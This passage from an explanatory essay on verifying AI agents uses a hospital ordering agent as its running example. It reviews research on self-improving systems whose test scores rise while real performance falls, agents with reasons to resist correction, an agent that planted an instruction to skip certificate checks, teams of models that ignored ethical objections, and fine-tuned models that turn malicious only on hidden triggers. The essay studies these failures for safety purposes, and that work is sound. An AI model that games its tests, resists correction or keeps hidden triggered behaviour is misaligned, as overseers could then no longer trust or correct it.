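| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. The gate detects only the gain, because the broken task was already failing the time limit. The same construction works for any even number of tasks. The measured score rises from zero to half the number of tasks, while the true score falls from the full number to half.

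The series involves no attacker and no self-reference, so it is a more realistic worry than q. Suppose the hospital tests its agent with a limit of ten seconds per order. An agent that spends a minute comparing suppliers fails every test. Updates that made the agent guess quickly could keep passing the tests while its purchases got worse.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cites research in which the score used to accept updates rose while correctness on an external measure fell.

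Moser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time with a larger time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. Comparing each version with the original under the same limit would not reveal them, because the original scored zero. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system learned the schedule of the longer tests.

### Whether a changing system can keep a certificate

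Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that only a self-modifying system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The argument treats self-modification as a fixed procedure Φ that turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe).

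The theorem has three conditions. The successor's behaviour must depend only on the original program's behaviour. Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. Under these conditions, some programs have the same safety status as their successors and others don't, and whether they match depends only on the original program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

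Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when someone knows that x is safe, no algorithm can determine in general whether its successor will be. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and Φ turns every program into one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that x is safe also knows that its successor isn't. The difficulty in this example is finding out whether x is safe.

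A system can in fact keep changing forever and keep its certificate. The argument is the invariant proof again, with updates as the steps:

- Start: the first version has a proof that a sound checker has accepted.
- Step: the system switches to a new version only after the checker has accepted a proof for the new version, including the handover.
- Conclusion: every version that ever runs has the property.

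Requiring a proof makes the method incomplete, because the system has to reject a safe new version if nobody finds a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply when the system may make only a small set of permitted changes, but describes this restriction as a sacrifice of generality. For some properties the sacrifice is small. The hospital, for example, could replace its language model every day with any other model, and the spending rule would still hold.

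Gumbau Mezquita is right that timing matters. If a new version starts work before the check is finished, nobody yet knows whether it is safe. The hospital can keep the old version running until the check is finished, but this is harder if the update is meant to fix a dangerous fault in the old version. In that case the agent should stop, and staff should order essential supplies by hand.

The paper also considers using one advanced AI to supervise another. It argues that any supervisor able to judge the full behaviour of a general AI must be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Proof checking avoids this regress because the system that proposes an update has to supply a proof that a small, fixed program can check. The checker has to stay outside the part that the system may rewrite. If the system could replace the checker with one it designed, the Löbian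 obstacle would return.

None of this helps with properties that nobody can prove about any version. For example, nobody has proved that the first version of the language model reports its reasons honestly, so the induction from one version to the next can't start.

### Agents that accept correction

An agent that keeps its goals will keep them even when they are wrong. The reasoning behind Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent with mistaken goals has a reason to stop the hospital from correcting them. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction. The usual definition has five parts: the agent shuts down when told to, doesn't prevent people from telling it to, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

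*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From highest weight to lowest, the scores reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the lower scores can make up for acting without approval.

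For example, suppose the weights are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 2 × 11 = 22. Acting can't raise the second score, because waiting already leaves the switch working. On the remaining three scores, acting could add at most 2 × 6 for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 × 1 for the task. That is 19, which is less than 22, so the agent waits.

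Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent that maximises suitably weighted scores waits for approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly or doesn't quite maximise them, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors.

However, the learned scores must be close to the true ones in every possible situation, not just on average. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough data. That seems optimistic, because learning a truthfulness score that is accurate everywhere, including in untested situations, is a large part of the original problem.

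For decisions over several rounds, the guarantee is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each safety margin to exceed everything the agent might gain later. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward one round from now, compared with the same reward today, and let m be the smallest of the three margins in the theorem. The definitions of the margins force the four safety weights to add up to at least 5m. The theorem also requires

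m > 2 × (sum of the weights) × γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 10m × γ/(1 − γ),

and this is possible only if γ is below 1/11. An agent like that barely plans ahead. The bound on the chance of failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ, or more than eleven, with each extra round. For ten rounds it is more than 2.5 billion times the bound for one, so the learned scores would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be of any use.

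In Nayebi's model, the action that creates a new agent copies the five scores into it by definition. Because the proof assumes this copying, the theorem doesn't show that a corrigible agent would choose to build corrigible successors. Copying the scores is a sensible design rule if the developer controls how the agent creates successors.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate these rules after an attacker has modified it. An earlier proof, in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), has a similar limit. Holtman adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where the agent even has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

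Both proposals would be most useful to a developer who could build an agent around a chosen set of scores. The hospital can't apply either theorem because it buys a language model whose training produced no such explicit scores. Its stop rule instead relies on the ordering software, which refuses orders after a stop command whether or not the agent accepts being stopped.

### Measuring drift

Without a proof, developers can at least measure how a system changes. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, revise its own answers for up to 20 rounds on 189 tasks covering programming, school mathematics and truthfulness. In each round they prompted the model with feedback on its last answer but left its weights unchanged, so the experiment concerns repeated revision rather than a system that rewrites itself.

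The researchers measured drift by comparing each answer with the model's first answer to the same task. Their index combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern. They used a small set of labelled examples to set a threshold of 0.44 for serious drift, and stopped the process if the index rose above it. They also checked explicit constraints, such as a ban on inventing facts.

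| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and produced all the violations, of which 91 were invented facts and 48 were overconfident statements.

The results don't show that the safeguards caused the low drift, because the researchers ran no comparison without them. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its count of 173 out of 189 tasks matches the higher figure.

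Distance from the first answer is also a doubtful measure of alignment, because it increases when a wrong answer is corrected and stays at zero when a harmful answer is repeated. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index may not reveal misalignment that was present at the start. An average of 0.33 therefore describes how much the answers changed, and can't be used as any of the probabilities in a proof.

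Measurements on ordinary tasks can also miss a fault that passes from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can modify both a second agent and its own improvement method. Researchers added tasks to its benchmark that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no outside authority has vouched for them. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

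A hospital agent with such an instruction might send an order and payment details to an impostor's website. Tests on genuine suppliers' sites would not reveal the fault, because skipping the certificate check makes no difference there. If the ordering software makes every connection and checks the certificates itself, no update to the agent can turn the check off.

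## Behaviour that appears only in groups or after training

Researchers use "emergent" for two problems that have little in common. A group of AI agents may do something that none of them does alone, and a model may learn behaviour that its developers did not train it to have. Engineers can usually specify what a group must not do, but a proof about a few agents may not hold for many. No specification forbids the behaviour that emerges from training, because nobody thought to include it.

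### Twelve hospitals and one supplier

Suppose several hospitals use copies of the same ordering agent and buy gloves from the same supplier. The supplier restocks to 1,000 boxes every morning and publishes its closing stock every evening. Each agent orders 60 boxes a day, or 120 if the stock closed below 300 the evening before.

With 11 agents, orders total 660 boxes a day and the supplier closes with 340 in stock, so it never runs out. With 12 agents, orders total 720 and the supplier closes with 280. The next day all 12 agents double their orders to 120 boxes each, 1,440 in total, but the supplier has only 1,000. Its stock closes at zero, so the agents order 120 each again the following day, and the shortage never ends, even though the hospitals still need only 720 boxes a day between them.

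An engineer who simulated every group of up to 11 agents from a normal start would find nothing wrong. Some of those groups are already fragile, though. Suppose a late delivery makes the stock close below 300 just once:

| Number of agents | What happens after the late delivery |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | The agents order double for a day and then return to normal. |
| 6 to 8 | The agents order double forever, but the stock lasts. |
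| 9 to 11 | The stock runs out every day from then on. |
| 12 or more | The stock runs out even without a late delivery. |

No agent breaks its own rules, and doubling an order when stock is low is a sensible precaution for one hospital. The problem arises in the shared stock, which a contract for a single agent can easily leave out.

### Proofs for any number of agents

A program can in principle check every state that a fixed number of simple agents can reach as a group. Parameterised verification means trying to prove a property for every number of agents at once. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that this problem is undecidable in general, even though each agent has only finitely many states.

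*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a short proof that no verifier can decide, in general, whether any group of agents, however large, ever reaches a given state. Each agent represents one cell on a Turing machine's tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state, and it exchanges messages with its two neighbours. If the machine halts, it has used a finite number of cells, N, so a group of N agents eventually reaches the halting state. If the machine never halts, no group of any size reaches that state. A verifier that could decide whether any group reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

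This proof needs agents with identities, because each one has to know its neighbours. Esparza explains that safety is decidable for anonymous agents that broadcast messages to the whole group. If ten such agents can reach an unsafe state, so can eleven, because the extra agent can't prevent anything the others do. A finite list of the smallest dangerous groups therefore describes all the dangerous ones, and an algorithm can find the list by working backwards from the unsafe state. But in the worst case, its running time grows faster than a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is the length of the agent's program. For liveness properties such as the supply rule, the broadcast problem is undecidable again.

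Engineers would prefer a cutoff, a number c such that a property that holds for groups of up to c members holds for groups of every size. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) surveys the known cases. One is a ring of identical components that pass round a token. Suppose hospitals took turns this way, and only the one holding the token could order. An extra hospital would lengthen the wait, but if no hospital can tell how long it has waited, a large ring behaves much like a small one. The cutoffs for such rings lie between 2 and 5, depending on the property. If the token also carries information, such as how much stock is left, whether a property holds for rings of every size becomes undecidable.

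Another cutoff applies when components can take certain steps only if at least one other component is in a particular state. If each component has Q states, it is enough to check groups of up to Q + 2 components. For example, an agent with three states (normal, worried and stopped) that became worried whenever it saw another worried agent would need checking only in groups of up to five.

Neither cutoff applies to the glove supplier, because its stock depends on how many agents order. No single cutoff works for all suppliers either. If the supplier restocked to 10,000 boxes and the agents doubled their orders below 3,000, the trouble would start at 117 agents instead of 12. Cutoffs also need careful proofs. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives a case in which no cutoff exists, and corrects an earlier paper that claimed a cutoff for too wide a class of formulas.

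### A threshold for swarms

Some properties are supposed to appear only once a group is large enough, such as robots gathering into a cluster. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) defines a property as emergent if, for some threshold t, every swarm of at least t robots has it. Smaller swarms may or may not have it.

Their procedure finds a suitable t and then checks one swarm of that size:

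1. Build an abstract model that follows a few robots individually and records only which states the others occupy, not how many robots are in each. This model is finite and covers larger swarms of every size.
2. List the model's possible behaviours, and stop following a repeated cycle once further repetitions can't affect the property.
3. Count how many robots are enough to produce all of these behaviours. That number is t.
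4. Check the property on a swarm of t robots with an ordinary model checker.

Once a swarm has t robots, adding more does not change whether the property holds. The procedure is sound and complete for the systems it covers.

The case study is the Beta algorithm, which is meant to keep robots together using simple local rules. A robot turns round if it loses contact with a neighbour and too few of its other neighbours can still detect the lost robot. If it gains neighbours, it makes a random right-angle turn, and otherwise it moves forward. The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid, and each can communicate one cell away. The property is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot and stay connected forever. The procedure gives a threshold of 16, and the property fails for 16 robots, so it fails for every larger swarm.

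This result is probably less damaging to the algorithm than it sounds, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio set the minimum number of neighbours in the first rule to zero. A robot can't have fewer than zero neighbours, so the rule as they describe it never applies, and the robots never turn back for a lost neighbour. A higher minimum might give a different result.

The method also can't handle the glove supplier directly, because the method's model of the environment reacts to which actions occur, not to how many agents take them. Language-model agents are harder still, since they choose partly at random and have far too many states to list. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) handles randomness, but the general problem is again undecidable and the paper's procedure doesn't always give an answer. *Verifying Emergence of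 Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) restricts the properties to a limited period and tests its method on an ant-inspired algorithm.

Work on language-model agents has not reached this stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers two studies that verify groups of agents, and both describe the group as a single sequence of steps. This can miss faults that arise when two agents act at once. For example, two agents could overspend a shared budget if both check it before either has recorded its order.

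### When a team behaves worse than its members

The evidence on teams of language models comes from experiments. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of agents built on the same model, using the same 12 tasks. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these ten on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. One task was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

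The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and communicated by email. An AI judge scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, while teams scored higher on business value. The ethics gap arose partly because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but without refusals it was still 2.27 points. Human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

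The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent asked only for a financial projection didn't consider who might be harmed. Second, agents that raised concerns had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having built a more balanced version itself. Single agents building the news recommender combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while the teams mostly left the safeguards out.

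The gap depends heavily on the model. These are the differences in ethics score between teams and single agents, this time on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 |

For the news recommender, the newer model improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, while GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. All these models are more than a year old, and the researchers designed the tasks so that profit conflicted with ethics. The experiment is good evidence that tests of single agents can't replace tests of the team, but it doesn't measure how often today's teams misbehave.

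Even a group of identical agents can drift away from what each would normally choose. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes an experiment with copies of one model that could hold either of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent learned the others' opinions and stated its own. Groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on the same opinion, but when enough agents started with the other opinion, the group settled on that one instead. Similarly, the groups of 9 to 11 hospital agents behave well from a normal start but never recover from one bad day.

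### Whether alignment composes

Großmann cites both experiments to support the broader claim that alignment does not compose. He argues that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify its use, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If people need a separate notion of alignment for the group, the original guarantee hasn't carried over. He also cites work in which changing only the order of agents' interactions altered a group's decisions. He acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned.

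Engineers can specify and enforce a property of the group. The glove supplier, for example, could divide 1,000 by the number of hospitals, round down, and refuse to sell any hospital more than that in a day. With n hospitals, total daily sales are at most n × (1,000/n) = 1,000. This limit holds for any number of hospitals, however the agents behave. With 12 hospitals the cap is 83 boxes, so even if every agent keeps asking for 120, each hospital still gets the 60 it needs. With 17 or more hospitals the cap falls below 60, because the supplier doesn't have enough gloves to give every hospital 60 boxes.

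Großmann answers that collective alignment only moves the problem up a level, since the group then interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. This can happen if, for example, hospitals that reach the cap all turn to a second supplier and empty its stock too. Someone would then have to add the second supplier to the specification, and the analysis might never be complete.

But his conclusion is too strong for properties that people can state precisely. Contracts can carry guarantees from the parts to the whole if they mention everything the parts share. His conclusion is more plausible for the consultancy, because "the proposal must not harm anyone" has no formula that a manager could pass on with each piece of work, so there is nothing to compose. Enforcement is also a practical obstacle. The supplier can enforce a cap on everyone, but no single hospital can, and many groups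 of AI agents have no equivalent of the supplier.

### Misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a misaligned answer rate of 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

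Insecure code is one of many triggers for emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A version trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The researchers also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a set of example answers, so the model probably already had some notion of a malicious character that training could strengthen.

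Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be affected more.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between a model's size and how badly it behaved after training. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score, and the training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design.

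The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The eight models in the later study have at most 70 billion parameters, and training them on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, roughly what Schreiber and Goldstein would predict for models of that size. But the same training raised the discrimination score by 0.18, a change that the original questions missed.

### Misalignment that the tests miss

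Several remedies seem to work at first. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learn the task before they become misaligned, so developers can stop training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models the original eight questions, both unchanged and with an added instruction to write the answer inside a code template.

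| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

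Early stopping has a related weakness, because developers choose the stopping point with a test and can avoid only the misalignment that the test detects. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

These results suggest a risk for the hospital if it fine-tunes its agent on past orders and a dishonest buyer had padded a few of them. The agent might answer every ordinary safety question well and misbehave only when it fills in an order form, which is what the hospital bought it to do. The hospital should therefore put its safety questions in the same format as real orders.

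The effect may not be stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to minor details of the training data. Models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but much of the apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. This sensitivity offers verifiers little reassurance, because it makes the result of any particular training run harder to predict.

### A property nobody named

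A verifier needs a formula to check, and before 2025 few people would have thought to write one forbidding a model trained on insecure code from recommending electrocution. The hospital's four rules don't cover this kind of advice either, so an agent could satisfy all four while telling a nurse to reuse needles. Adding a rule against reusing needles would still leave other dangerous advice unchecked.

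One way around this is to compare two models instead of naming a behaviour. The hospital could require the fine-tuned model to act as the original did on everything except ordering. No existing tool could prove this about a large language model, but testers can give both models the same prompts and look for differences in their responses. Domingues and colleagues do something similar for their eight behaviours.

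The phrase "everything except ordering" is hard to apply. Somebody has to decide whether a fishing trip counts as a matter of fish recipes, and that decision determines whether the test would catch the poisoner. The rule also forbids improvements and preserves any fault in the original model. It is still a better starting point than a list of forbidden sentences, because a surprising difference can alert testers to behaviour they had never considered.

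### Alarms, internal signals and limits on effects

Anomaly detection applies the same idea during use, by raising an alarm when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Its main weakness is that most alarms can be false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the hospital's normal orders and half of the harmful ones, and the agent places a harmful order once in every 1,000. At 200 orders a day, ten days would bring about 20 false alarms and one real one. Staff might well stop reading the alarms. If the hospital calibrates the detector after the fine-tuning that caused the problem, the detector's baseline will also include the harmful orders.

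Alarms can work better for groups if they track the right quantity. An alarm on total glove orders would go off when 12 agents raised their orders from 720 boxes to 1,440, but by then the stock would be gone. An alarm on closing stock could give the supplier a night to impose a cap on orders.

Interpretability can also warn of misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They picked the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features that had become most active after bad training, and strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful, a "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. In some cases the feature revealed a problem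 before the model's answers did.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web pages that best matched these features contained stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. Developers could use such predictions to decide which questions to test most heavily.

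Monitoring internal features is the most promising way to notice behaviour that nobody asked about, because it doesn't depend on asking the right question. But Wang and colleagues found their features using models they already knew were misaligned and a grader that defined misalignment. A new kind of bad behaviour might use different features, and a hidden persona might stay inactive until its trigger appears. Other internal signals have done worse. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that changes in the size and direction of training updates did not reliably coincide with the onset of misalignment. None of these methods gives a bound on the chance of harm, so their results can't be used in a proof.

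A limit on effects, such as the spending rule, is the only one of these responses with a proof. The proof holds however training has changed the model, but it covers only actions the software can check. To protect the nurse from dangerous advice, the hospital would have to stop the agent from writing free text to staff and let it send only fixed messages, such as "saline ordered, arriving Tuesday". That would be safe, but staff could no longer ask the agent about anything the messages don't cover.
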